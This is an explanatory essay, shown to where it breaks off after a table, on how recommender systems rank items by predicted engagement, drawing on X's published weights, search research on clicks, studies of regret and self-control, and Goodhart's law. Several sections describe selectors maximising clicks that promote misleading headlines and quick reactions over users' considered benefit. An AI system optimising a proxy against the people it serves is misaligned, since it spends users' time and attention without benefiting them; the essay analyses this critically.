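# How recommender systems shape users' choices: engagement goals and relevance to the user

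## What a recommender system does and who chooses through it

A recommender system is the interface between the users of an online service and its catalogue of options, such as news articles, videos, posts or products. A learning program behind the interface, the selector, determines what each user sees, in what order and form, and when. Examples include Facebook's feed, Netflix's rows of films and the column of further videos beside a YouTube clip. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, call the selector an "intelligent software agent" and extend the description to video games and fitness devices, where the relevant actions are moves in a game or physical exercise.

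Users come with a need, such as a fact, an hour's entertainment or more exercise. The catalogue is usually far too large to search by hand. Around 2006 Netflix had about 18,000 videos, a tiny number by social media standards (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, 2023). Reading through that list at ten seconds a title would still have taken fifty hours. The recommender on X, formerly Twitter, reportedly starts from more than 100 million posts (Business Today, *Decoding X’s algorithm*), while the average user sees 20 to 30 a day (Social Media Today, *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*).

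In the simplest models of choice, a person lists every option, works out the consequences of each and takes the best. Herbert Simon's 1956 work on "bounded rationality" started from the fact that people lack the information, memory and time to do this. They rely instead on heuristics, rules of thumb that work well in familiar settings but can fail outside them. A selector that removes the worst options helps such a person by letting her spend her limited attention on comparing a few promising ones. Burr and colleagues accept this argument for recommender systems, but they worry about the selector's reward. It usually depends on engagement (recorded actions such as clicks and watch time), so it may not reflect how well an item meets the user's need.

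### The cycle and its two utility functions

Burr and colleagues describe the exchange as a repeating cycle. The selector picks an action from those available to it, such as showing five videos in a certain order. The user then opens one of the videos, scrolls past them all, or leaves. Her response determines the selector's reward, the number that the program is designed to increase. The program also uses the information her response provides about her to update its model before the next round.

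Some services ask people what they want. A hotel booking site, for example, may ask whether price or location matters more. Watching what people do is often cheaper and interrupts nobody, so most recommender systems learn mainly from behaviour, though a log of clicks doesn't record why people clicked. Asking has lately become easier. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) announced in October that Facebook users can type what they want more or less of and see their recommendations change within the same session. Facebook uses these requests in addition to the behavioural record.

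Selector and user both face a decision under uncertainty, and Burr and colleagues use one formula for both:

EU(a, s) = Σ P(outcome | a, s) × U(a, outcome)

Here s is the current state, a is an available action, P is the probability of an outcome if the decision-maker takes action a in state s, and U is the value of that outcome to the decision-maker. The sum over all possible outcomes is the action's expected utility. An ideal decision-maker computes the expected utility of every available action and takes the action with the highest.

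For the selector, the state includes everything the service has recorded about the user, the actions are the possible selections of items, and the outcomes are the user's responses. If the utility U is 1 for a click and 0 for any other response, expected utility is the probability of a click. A selector with that goal maximises the click-through rate, the share of showings that end in a click.

For the user, the state includes the list on her screen, and her actions are to open an item, scroll on or leave. If she wants to know whether the trains will run tomorrow, the outcomes might include finding the answer or losing ten minutes reading an argument about the railways. Her P is her estimate, based on a headline and a picture, of what each link leads to, and her U measures how well each outcome meets her need.

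The selector and the user have different utility functions, even though one click affects both. A click on the quarrel adds 1 to the selector's total but may leave the user worse off than if she had put the phone away. The interaction is cooperative where the two functions rank outcomes alike and partly competitive where they diverge. Better data alone does not close the gap, because a selector can have an accurate model of what the user values and use it only to predict what she will click.

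### How the selector ranks items

Scoring every item in a large catalogue for every user would take too long, so a recommender system first narrows the catalogue to a smaller set of candidates. This usually leaves a few hundred, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute; Business Today gives a figure of about 1,500 for X. In the documentation of its published code, X (2026) describes two pools of candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts similar to those she has engaged with before, from accounts she doesn't follow. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and anything from accounts she has blocked or muted.

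Next, the program predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each remaining candidate. X's documentation lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, watching a video, muting the author and reporting the post. Meta says Facebook's feed uses more than 100 prediction models. Most predict engagement, but one estimates whether the user would consider the post worth her time. Meta trains that model on survey answers.

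The program multiplies each predicted probability by a weight, adds up the results to score each candidate, and sorts the candidates by score. After sorting, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author, and Facebook avoids showing several posts from the same page in a row. Facebook then adds recommended posts from outside the user's connections and, finally, advertisements. Each service logs what the user does with the feed and uses the log to make the next round of predictions.

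An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a click has weight 1, a share 5 and a reply 10, and the model has produced these probabilities for two items:

| Item | Click (×1) | Share (×5) | Reply (×10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.30 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.50 |

B scores higher, though the user is only half as likely to click it. More than half of B's score comes from the 3% chance that she will reply. If the operator cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 2 and the predictions stay the same, both items score 0.26, and at any lower weight A scores higher.

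The score follows the expected-utility formula, with the weights as U and the predictions as P, so whoever sets the weights defines the selector's utility function. A user can both click and reply, so the actions are not mutually exclusive outcomes, but the expected total is still the sum of the separate terms.

X made its weights public in August 2026. According to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*, a predicted like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a new follow 8. Negative reactions have much larger weights, about −43 for marking a post "not interested" and −234 for reporting it. A 1% chance of "not interested" therefore lowers a post's score by 0.43 points, enough to cancel an 86% chance of a like. So a selector that runs on engagement can still weigh dislike heavily, but only if the user expresses it through a button, which someone who reads on in irritation does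 not do.

### Where the predictions come from

A recommender system predicts what a person will do with an item based on what similar people did with similar items. Methods differ in how they measure similarity.

Collaborative filtering uses only the record of who engaged with what. If people who finished one series tend to finish another, it can recommend the second to anyone who has finished the first, with no data on the plot or genre of either. Its early form, which Amazon brought to a mass audience in the late 1990s, is familiar from the line "customers who bought this also bought that".

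A later version, matrix factorisation, came to prominence through a contest that Netflix opened in 2006, with 100 million ratings from half a million users and a prize of a million dollars. The ratings can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. Nearly all the cells are empty, since nobody has seen more than a small part of the catalogue. The method assumes that each film contains a set of hidden attributes in varying amounts, and that each user likes each attribute to some degree. To predict a rating, the program multiplies the user's liking for each attribute by the film's amount of it and adds the products. It searches for the values of liking and amount that best reproduce the filled cells, then uses them to fill the empty ones. One attribute may correspond to "funny" and another to "informative", but the program works without such labels.

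Content-based filtering compares the items themselves, usually by title, description, language or topic. For example, it recommends a fourth sourdough video to someone who has watched three. It helps most with new items, which have no history of engagement for collaborative filtering to use. As that history accumulates, users' behaviour becomes more informative than the item's content, and most large services combine both methods. New users have no history either, so the system relies on language, location and other demographic facts until they build one.

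The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves records of over half a million videos. X's current system turns a user's history and each post into lists of numbers, compares them using the same multiply-and-add step as matrix factorisation, and retrieves the posts that match her history best. It estimates her interests from the last 128 posts she engaged with, according to Social Media Today.

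Even so, individual predictions are poor. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The methods work in aggregate because a small improvement in those odds, repeated over billions of recommendations, changes what a population reads and watches.

### What the selector controls besides the items

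The user makes the final choice, but the recommender system arranges the list she chooses from, and the arrangement affects what she picks. Position is the clearest example. People pay more attention to the top of a feed regardless of what is there, so a click on the first item is partly due to its position. When the system learns from its logs, it has to separate that effect from the user's interest in the item. Users may not see items low in the feed at all. In 2016, Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

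The images and descriptions shown with each item can also vary by user. Netflix personalises film thumbnails, and some years ago Black users complained of thumbnails that featured Black actors with minor parts. Netflix answered that it does not ask for anyone's race. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that the users and the company could both be right, because a program that looks for patterns in viewing histories can infer something close to race even if its data does not record it.

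A service also shapes choices through timing, defaults and how easily users can leave. It can show an item now or hold it for the evening. X opens on its algorithmic For You feed (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*), and Facebook keeps its newest-first view in a separate tab, so users who prefer another arrangement have to find it. Users can leave at any time, but that is seldom in the service's interest, and the service can make it less likely, for instance by loading the next video before they ask for one.

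Strictly speaking, the learning program controls only some of what is on this list. Staff choose the default tab and the layout, often by testing variants on samples of users (Google tested 41 shades of blue for its links), and the program selects the content to display. Because users see the combined result, Burr and colleagues treat the interface as largely, if not entirely, under the selector's control.

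### Three borderline cases

A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. It has no model of the user, predicts nothing and doesn't change in response to her clicks, so it contains no selector in the sense used here. It is still not neutral, because putting the newest post first favours accounts that post often, and where people can repost, her contacts do some of the selecting. Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, is a borderline case. It ranked posts by how recently the user had interacted with the poster, by type of content and by age. Her behaviour therefore affected her feed, but engineers had set the formula by hand and no program learned from the results.

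The editor of a newspaper's front page has goals, a picture of the readers and some feedback from sales or traffic, but no learning program to make a separate page for each reader. Everybody gets the same selection, which a critic can buy and read. With a personalised feed, nobody outside the company sees the full range of what users are shown.

A search engine does fit the definition. The user states her need in the query, which limits what the program can plausibly return, whereas a feed has almost no such limit. Burr and colleagues call search an exception among recommender systems because a user who finds her link and leaves counts as a success, while lingering suggests that the results didn't help. A system therefore doesn't have to be rewarded for keeping people on the page to be a recommender system, and operators choose that reward for some products but not others.

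### In what sense the selector is an agent

Burr and colleagues adapt their definition of an agent from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It covers any program that one can describe as having a model of its environment, using the model to take actions that further its goals, and updating the model with what happens next. The definition does not assume feelings, intentions or awareness. A selector can fill a feed with quarrels without any representation of a quarrel, using only numbers that predict replies. The program also does not have to calculate the expected-utility formula. Many selectors use learned shortcuts to estimate the reward of an action directly, in which case the formula describes their behaviour but not their internal calculations.

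People set a recommender system's goal. According to Burr and colleagues, the designer chooses the utility function and keeps it fixed while the program learns everything else. In practice, the function may change after a few weeks. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, an X user who reads each release of the company's code, lists five successive weights for "not interested" between August and December 2026, falling from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, so the penalty shrank slightly relative to a like, from about 86 times its weight to about 79.

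## Relevance, engagement and benefit

X's weights set how much a like counts in an item's favor and a report counts against it when the selector ranks items, but they do not determine whether the user gains anything. Answering that requires distinguishing relevance, engagement and benefit. Relevance is how well an item meets the need the user came with. Engagement is what the service records the user doing, such as clicking, watching, replying, buying or coming back. Benefit is how much better off the user is, by a standard they would endorse on reflection.

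No two of relevance, engagement and benefit always occur together. Someone who wants to know whether the trains will run tomorrow may read "all services cancelled" in a preview and put her phone away. The item was relevant and she benefited, but the service recorded no engagement. Someone else, who has an exam at nine, wants an hour's entertainment at one in the morning and finds exactly the series she was hoping for. The series is relevant and she watches to the end, but she would have been better off asleep.

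Burr and colleagues point out that the same selector can be described as maximising relevance for the user or as maximising the click-through rate, and that the technical literature often conflates the two. The usual way of scoring recommender systems encourages this. A common score is precision, the share of recommended items that are relevant, and researchers who have only a log of clicks count an item as relevant if the user clicked it. A system that attracts more clicks therefore counts as more relevant by definition. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, still describe scores based on users' behaviour as the dominant way to evaluate these systems. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems*, call for a shift from engagement to designs that benefit people, and *We're Still Doing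 It (All) Wrong* (2025) proposes human goals in place of precision and similar scores.

### Relevant to what?

Information retrieval, the field behind search engines, has a stricter notion of relevance. The textbook chapter *Information retrieval system evaluation* measures relevance against the user's information need, not against the words she types. In its example, a user wants to know whether red wine reduces the risk of a heart attack more than white wine does. A page can contain every word of her query and still not address that question. Similarly, someone who types "python" may want to buy a snake or learn to program, and a page that is relevant to one need is useless for the other.

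Relevance is a relation between an item and a person in a situation. Saracevic (2007), reviewing thirty years of research on relevance, separates the program's version of it (how well an item matches the query) from the user's own assessment. He also reports a finer scheme by Dagobert Soergel, in which an item is topically relevant if it can help to answer the question, pertinent if the user can also understand and use it, and has utility if it tells the user something new as well. A cardiology paper may be topically relevant but not pertinent for a reader who can't follow the statistics. An article the reader saw yesterday may still be pertinent, but it has no utility because it tells the reader nothing new.

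### How a click came to count as a judgement

Early retrieval systems asked users to judge search results. Salton and Buckley review this method in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*. The user marks some of the first results as relevant, and the program revises her query and searches again. The method relies on people often finding it hard to describe what they want but easy to recognise it. In an example from *Relevance feedback and pseudo relevance feedback*, a user searches an image collection for "bike" and selects four of the pictures, and the next results are much closer to what she meant.

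The best-known procedure, Rocchio's algorithm, represents the query and every document as lists of numbers and computes:

new query = α × old query + β × (average of documents marked relevant) − γ × (average of documents marked not relevant)

The constants α, β and γ set how far the marks move the query. The formula uses the user's opinion directly, but few users give one, as *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) notes.

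Search companies therefore turned to behavior they could already observe, such as clicks. The search engine DirectHit ranked pages higher if users clicked on them more often, on the assumption that a clicked page was probably relevant. *Indirect relevance feedback* points out that this also assumes the summaries on the results page are a fair guide to the pages themselves. The operator treats a click as an opinion of the page, like the one a user gives by marking a document, although the user has only decided to take a look based on a title and a line or two of text.

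In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tested how far an operator can rely on clicks as a sign of relevance. They tracked students' eye movements while the students answered ten questions using Google, and had other people judge the results for relevance. For some students, they secretly swapped the top two results or reversed the whole list. The samples were small, with usable recordings from 29 students in one phase and 16 in the next, but the students clearly trusted Google's order. With the normal ranking, when the judges thought the top result was better than the second, students picked the top one in 19 of 20 choices between the two. When the judges preferred the second, students still picked the top one in 5 of 7. Students also chose less relevant results when the whole list was worse.

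A click is therefore a poor absolute judgement, but Joachims and colleagues found that it works fairly well as a comparison. If a user passes over the second result and clicks the third, she probably found the third more promising. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges' in about 81% of cases, while two judges agreed with each other in about 90%. However, the user is mostly comparing summaries. *The Anatomy of Relevance*, a 2015 paper on search evaluation, likewise distinguishes, in models of clicking, between the relevance a user perceives in the snippet, which drives the click, and the relevance of the document.

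### How much thought each kind of engagement takes

A click takes about a second, and the user makes it before she has seen the item. Dwell time, which is how long she keeps an item open, does depend on the content. But when the next video starts automatically and plays until she stops it, dwell time can accumulate without any decision to watch. Early evidence on reading time was mixed. Joachims and colleagues cite one study in which it indicated interest in news stories and another, on search, in which it varied too much between people and tasks to indicate relevance.

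Writing a reply takes more effort than clicking, but an angry reader may write one faster than a thoughtful one. A purchase costs money, which gives most people a reason to stop and think, though some buy on impulse. Retention is a more plausible sign of benefit than a click because it builds up over days, giving users time away from the screen to reconsider, although people also come back out of habit. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, states that higher retention "should reflect greater consumer welfare", but its model measures only what people choose.

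This ordering is rough, because people can do any of these things with or without much thought. A reader may compare six headlines carefully before clicking, and a subscriber may renew only because she forgot to cancel.

### Better off than what, and by which standard?

Benefit depends on what the user would otherwise have done. Uğurel and Yabe work this out for trips to restaurants and other places, where the cost of a bad recommendation is easy to see. They define the net utility of a trip as

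U = V − C + ε

where V is the value of the activity to the user, C is the cost of getting there in time and money, and ε covers whatever the model leaves out. Ordinary recommender systems pursue signals that track V and know little about C. A popular restaurant across town may suit the user's taste and still leave her wishing she had gone to the café nearby.

Uğurel and Yabe propose two tests for a system to apply before it recommends anything. The first requires a high enough probability that U is at least zero, meaning that the trip is no worse than staying at home. The second requires low expected regret, defined as the utility of the best available option minus the utility of the recommended one. A pleasant dinner can pass the first test but fail the second because somewhere closer would have been better. The regret test is demanding, since few people would find the best option in a whole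 city on their own. If no option passes, the system can recommend nothing and leave the user to choose. Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe the evening a real user would have had without the recommendation. The same difficulty applies to a feed, where what users mainly stand to lose is time.

A service could judge whether a user is "better off" by her satisfaction in the moment, asking her straight after a video whether she enjoyed it. It could instead use endorsement on reflection, meaning whether she is later glad she spent her time that way, knowing what she gave up for it. Or it could measure her well-being over weeks or months, using questionnaires on mood, sleep, life satisfaction or symptoms of depression.

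Momentary enjoyment, measured well-being and the user's considered judgement often agree, but not always. A user may enjoy each clip in a series and still be annoyed the next day about the lost evening. She may find a documentary about a famine unpleasant to watch but be glad she saw it. Someone who follows a war in her home country may have a lower mood for weeks and still insist on reading the news, so her measured well-being conflicts with her considered judgement. A user may also approve of her late-night viewing only because she hasn't noticed its effect on her sleep. A well-being measure can detect that effect, and she can then reconsider. Considered judgement can take account of the other two standards, since the user can weigh the pleasure against the lost sleep once she knows about both, but it is the hardest of the three to record.

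### Four combinations, and search as a test case

Engagement and benefit can combine in four ways:

- A user opens an article on how to contest a parking fine, follows the advice and gets her money back. She engages and benefits.
- She clicks a headline that hints her bank is about to collapse and finds an advertisement for savings accounts. She engages without benefiting.
- She asks a search engine how many grams there are in an ounce, reads the number at the top of the results page and leaves. She benefits without clicking anything.
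- She scrolls past a useless video about a game she doesn't play. There is neither engagement nor benefit.

A click log records both the bank headline and the parking advice as clicked, and both the answered question and the ignored video as not clicked. A selector that learns only from that log will tend to promote misleading headlines and demote direct answers.

Search engines have faced this problem because a user who gets a correct answer no longer needs to search. Researchers call it "good abandonment" when a user finds what she needs without clicking a result or rewording her query. *Why Don't You Click* (2021) cites earlier work that found this common, especially on phones. But a user may also leave because nothing on the page looked worth opening, as *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) notes, and both cases look the same in a click log.

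Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, most of them at Microsoft, had trained judges watch recordings of search sessions and decide whether each query had succeeded:

| | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| User clicked a result | 4,684 | 325 |
| User clicked nothing | 1,008 | 887 |

About 53% of the queries without a click succeeded, and 6.5% of those with a click failed. The researchers chose many difficult sessions, so these rates don't represent search in general. In this sample, a click was good evidence that a query had succeeded, but the lack of one was very weak evidence either way. Feeds may well differ, because people often open them without a question that an item could answer.

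Hwang and colleagues trained a model to tell the two kinds of exit apart, using the judges' decisions. The model combines signals, so a long stay on the results page suggests success if the user scrolls little and doesn't reword her query, but difficulty if she scans the whole page and tries again. Among queries without a click, the model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In one experiment with a new ranking model, clicks went up while predicted good abandonment went down, so a team that looked only at clicks would have seen a clear improvement. However, the judges did not ask the users anything, so they also inferred success or failure from behaviour.

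In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe a puzzling outcome from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A bug in an experiment gave users very poor results, yet distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who couldn't find an answer searched again, and they clicked on advertisements because the ordinary results were no use. Queries per user is queries per session multiplied by sessions per user. Failed searches increase queries per session, whereas trust in the search engine should increase sessions per user.

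Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu in *Introduction and Motivation*. Sessions per user measures retention, which is a form of engagement. Hwang and colleagues compared their own success measure with sessions per user across twelve experiments. The two measures agreed in seven and disagreed in one, and the other four were inconclusive. However, sessions per user has not itself been proved to track benefit to users.

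### Functional misalignment

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) uses the term "functional misalignment" for a structural mismatch between what a system optimises and what people want, need or value. Unlike Bing, where a bug produced the misleading numbers, such a system works as designed, but the signals it optimises diverge systematically from what matters to its users.

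Lerman gives three mechanisms. First, people's quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than their considered judgements, so a program that learns from behaviour mostly learns about the reactions. Second, the program's output affects what people do next, which becomes its new training data. Third, these loops run across millions of people at once and can produce results that nobody intended. Her example is MusicLab, an experiment in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. Songs with an early lead got better positions and then more downloads. Different songs became hits in otherwise identical settings, and a song's quality, as measured in a control group, poorly predicted its success.

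Much of this is familiar from the older idea of a bad proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in poorly for the one people care about. Burr and colleagues warned in 2018 of the hidden harms of proxies and described similar feedback loops. Lerman's main addition is the claim that clicks err in a consistent direction, towards quick reactions. Random errors would tend to cancel out over millions of clicks, so more data would help. But if the errors are biased, more data gives a more precise estimate of the wrong thing, and better prediction could even make the problem worse. The collective mechanism also goes beyond the usual proxy problem. MusicLab had no personalised predictions, so popularity could diverge from quality without any wrong prediction about an individual.

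Lerman's paper is a conceptual synthesis and reports no new experiment. Her central claim is that records of behaviour lean towards quick reactions. This still needs testing on each service, and she proposes experiments to separate quick reactions from considered ones. The Microsoft work also qualifies her point about data, since scrolling and reworded queries are behavioural data too, and they helped to identify successful searches. But they helped because human judges had first established which patterns went with success. That fits Lerman's recommendation to ask people for their considered preferences as well as recording what they do.

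### Is "real benefit" paternalistic or undefined?

A critic may object that the word "benefit" conceals an opinion about how other people should spend their time. If a user clicks on celebrity gossip every evening, an engineer or a philosopher has no obvious standing to tell her that she would be better off with something else. The critic can add that there may be no fact about what would benefit her. Burr and colleagues concede that a user may not have a "real goal or intention", and they cite research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when they face a choice.

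The charge of paternalism is strong when outsiders set the standard for what benefits a user, but much weaker when the standard is the user's own later judgement. If she reads gossip and still likes it the next morning, she can count it as a benefit. Saracevic quotes a precedent from information retrieval, Don Swanson's account of subjective relevance, in which the person who made the request is "the final arbiter". Users do sometimes disapprove of their own behaviour. Burr and colleagues cite 2017 figures from the campaign group Time Well Spent and Moment, an app that tracks phone use, in which people spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook and 64% regretted their use of it. People who install a tracker probably worry about their phones more than most, so the figure may be high for users in general, but it still shows that many people can distinguish what they did from what they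 would endorse.

If people construct preferences on the spot, clicks do not reveal settled preferences either. An operator that rewards clicks is still choosing a standard, because it favours the user's judgement when she clicks over her judgement the next day.

Users' later judgements also have faults. People forget, and some will claim to prefer serious journalism because it sounds better. Their answers may depend on whether the service asks after an hour or after a month, and months of recommendations may have changed the tastes they judge by. These are reasons to ask more than once and to compare the answers with other evidence. Benefit is still a meaningful concept despite these problems, just as relevance is still meaningful when relevance judges disagree.

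An operator that acts on the standard again risks paternalism. A user's regret about watching videos last night does not by itself entitle the service to withhold videos tonight. Burr and colleagues ask whether favouring a healthier diet of news over clickbait would be a form of coercion. They also note that a user who browses the full catalogue instead of following good recommendations may gain autonomy but make a worse choice. She may reasonably want that freedom, even if she would later agree that the recommendation was better.

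## The argument that engagement shows what users want

An operator accused of neglecting users' benefit can reply that its recommender system already defers to them, since nobody forces anyone to click. Spelled out, the reply has four premises:

1. A logged action, such as a click or a finished video, records a choice.
2. People's choices reveal their preferences.
3. People are better off when they get what they prefer.
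4. The first three links still hold once a program selects items in order to produce the action.

If all four are true, a selector that maximises engagement also benefits users, and nobody else has to decide what is good for them. People who defend advertisers use the same reasoning. *Behavioral advertising and consumer* (2021) describes a version in which the higher click-through rates of targeted advertisements count as evidence of benefit, because people who are more likely to click and buy presumably benefit from doing so.

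The argument can hold even if users click on some things by mistake and regret some of the evenings they spend on a platform, as long as more engagement goes with more benefit on average.

### What a logged action records

People sometimes click by accident, especially on small screens. These clicks distort engagement data little if they are spread about equally across items. The data is more misleading when some items gain engagement without anyone choosing them, as when videos collect watch time through autoplay. An operator can correct for this, for example by counting only the videos that users open themselves.

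A harder problem is that users choose only among the items they see. *Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies of Amazon. In the first, economists recorded searches with a browser extension and found that shoppers seldom looked past the first couple of results. In the second, the economists replaced some of the results with products from further down the list, and these sold at least as well as the products they displaced would have. A purchase under these conditions shows that the shopper found the product acceptable compared with those shown near it, but not that she would have picked it from the whole catalogue.

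Defenders can answer that every choice is made from a limited menu. A diner who orders the soup reveals something about her tastes even if the kitchen makes only eight dishes, and an operator can learn more by randomly varying the items it shows. That seems right, but the operator can't include what the user might do outside the app. When she closes it, the log records that she left but not whether she went to bed, opened a rival app or phoned her sister. For most clicks, the first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form, which is that the user chose this item over a few visible others and whatever else she had in mind at that moment.

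### Revealed and stated preferences

Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, an idea that goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. Behaviour has an advantage as evidence because people can say they like a film without spending two hours watching it.

Still, the two kinds of preference differ in a fairly regular way. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) cites a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, which found that customers watched films in a different order from the one in which they queued them. In a personal example, one of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, as their first Netflix disc and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher eventually watched it on a fifteen-hour flight.

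Anwar and colleagues explain such cases by giving each item two values for each user. Its enrichment, u, is what she genuinely wants to get from it, and its temptation, v, is its immediate appeal. She chooses the option with the highest value of

λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on enrichment. The important assumption is that λ is higher when people rate something than when they decide what to watch, because rating takes more thought.

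Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a string of comic clips has 2 and 6. A user who chooses with a weight of λ = 0.25 on enrichment and the rest on temptation gives the documentary 3.5 and the clips 5, so she watches the clips. If she later rates both with λ = 0.75, the documentary gets 6.5 and the clips 3. A selector that learns only from her choices would rank the clips higher. That ranking would correctly predict what she watches the next night, but it would not match her later ratings.

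### Evidence on regret and self-control

The model assumes that people act against their own wishes, and whether they often do is an empirical question. The regret figures from Time Well Spent and Moment are weak evidence. People who install a tracker may not be typical users, and Burr and colleagues give neither the sample size nor the wording of the question. Someone who regrets ten minutes of an hour might also give the same answer as someone who regrets all of it.

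Burr and colleagues also describe a 2012 experiment in which researchers took the most-clicked articles in the "Top Stories" sections of six news outlets, including the BBC, and paired each with a less popular article from the same section on the same day. They trained a program on these pairs to score how appealing a title and short description were to an outlet's readers. When they used the program's scores for BBC readers to rank 33 British and American outlets, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* ranked above the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that readers may not go looking for tabloid stories but can't resist them when they see them.

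However, these readers had also chosen to visit the BBC's site, and that choice revealed a different preference from their choice of headlines. Revealed preference theory gives no reason to treat the preference shown by headline choices as the true one. A service that trains its selector on clicks treats it that way because clicks are the data it has.

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran a firmer test in 2020, an experiment published as *Digital Addiction*. About 2,000 American adults installed an app on their Android phones that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set themselves daily limits. They earned nothing by doing so, yet their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People who expect to stop when they have had enough have no reason to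 set limits in advance, so the limits suggest that many participants expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

Other participants, paid to cut their use for three weeks, reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used these services 19 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

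The exact share of use caused by self-control problems, estimated at 31%, depends on the model, and 2020 was an unusual year for measuring how long people spend on their phones. But a defender of the argument can't dismiss users' time limits as mere words, because setting a limit is itself behaviour and reveals a preference for less use. The estimate also partly supports the defender, since it implies that self-control problems don't cause the other 69% of use.

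In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Amanda Agan and colleagues studied what happens when a program learns from behaviour that people barely think about. They audited two Facebook programs in the United States and India. One ranks friends' posts in the feed and learns from quick reactions, while the other suggests new friends and learns from slower decisions. The feed was less likely to show white users their Black friends' posts, and less likely to show Muslim users their Hindu friends' posts. The friend suggestions showed no detectable bias of this kind. The two programs differ in other ways too, so the audits alone could not establish the cause, but in a laboratory experiment, more automatic choices also produced a more biased program. Many of the Facebook users affected would presumably be dismayed to learn that their own reactions had trained the feed to do this.

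Operators should not necessarily trust what people say over engagement data. When social media companies ask whether a post was worth the user's time, the answers tend to track engagement closely, so asking may add less than one would hope. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (2018) presents the disagreement as a dialogue about which measure a company should use. One proposal is to measure engagement with the options a user prefers. Another is to measure the regret she feels after carefully reviewing a timeline of what she did. A third speaker thinks it is unfair to leave each person to work out the good life alone, and wants to learn from similar users with more experience of life.

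The second premise is true of many choices, but a sizeable minority are exceptions, and these tend to be the quick reactions that Lerman describes.

### When people want what is bad for them

Someone may want a thing calmly and consistently and still be worse off for getting it. A woman who believes that a supplement cures migraine may click on an advertisement for it, buy a bottle and be pleased with the purchase the next day. Her preference rests on a false belief, not a lack of self-control, and satisfying it costs her money and may delay a treatment that works.

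Defenders can reply that users learn to stop clicking on a source that keeps disappointing them, and the recommender then stops recommending it. This works well for jokes, songs and pictures, which users can judge within seconds, but badly for factual claims. A reader who never checks a claim won't be disappointed if it is false, so she doesn't learn to avoid its source. Asking users to rate what they read doesn't solve the problem, because they often rate misinformation as informative.

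Philosophers usually repair the third premise by counting only the preferences a person would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. This makes the premise much more plausible and brings it close to the standard of what a user would endorse on reflection. But the second premise would then have to be that clicks reveal what people would want if they knew the facts. The woman's click on the supplement reveals only what she wants while believing something false.

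Adults may be entitled to make their own mistakes, as a defender of the argument might reply. That freedom is a reason for an operator to let people find the advertisement for the supplement, but not to put it at the top of their feeds or count the click as a benefit.

### Goodhart's law

The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. Even if clicks are a good sign of benefit when people browse a catalogue by themselves, they may stop being one when a program searches the catalogue for whatever gets the most clicks. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

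An invented catalogue of 1,000 videos shows how a proxy can fail only when a system optimizes strongly for it. Of these, 990 are ordinary. Their benefit to a viewer ranges from 1 to 10 points, with 99 videos at each level, and their click-through rate in per cent equals that number, so viewers click a 7-point video 7% of the times it appears. The other ten videos have misleading titles. Viewers click them 15% of the time and end up 5 points worse off.

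| Videos the selector shows | Average benefit of a video |
|---|---|
| Any of the 1,000, at random | 5.4 |
| The 500 with the highest click-through rates | 7.8 |
| The ten with the highest click-through rates | −5 |

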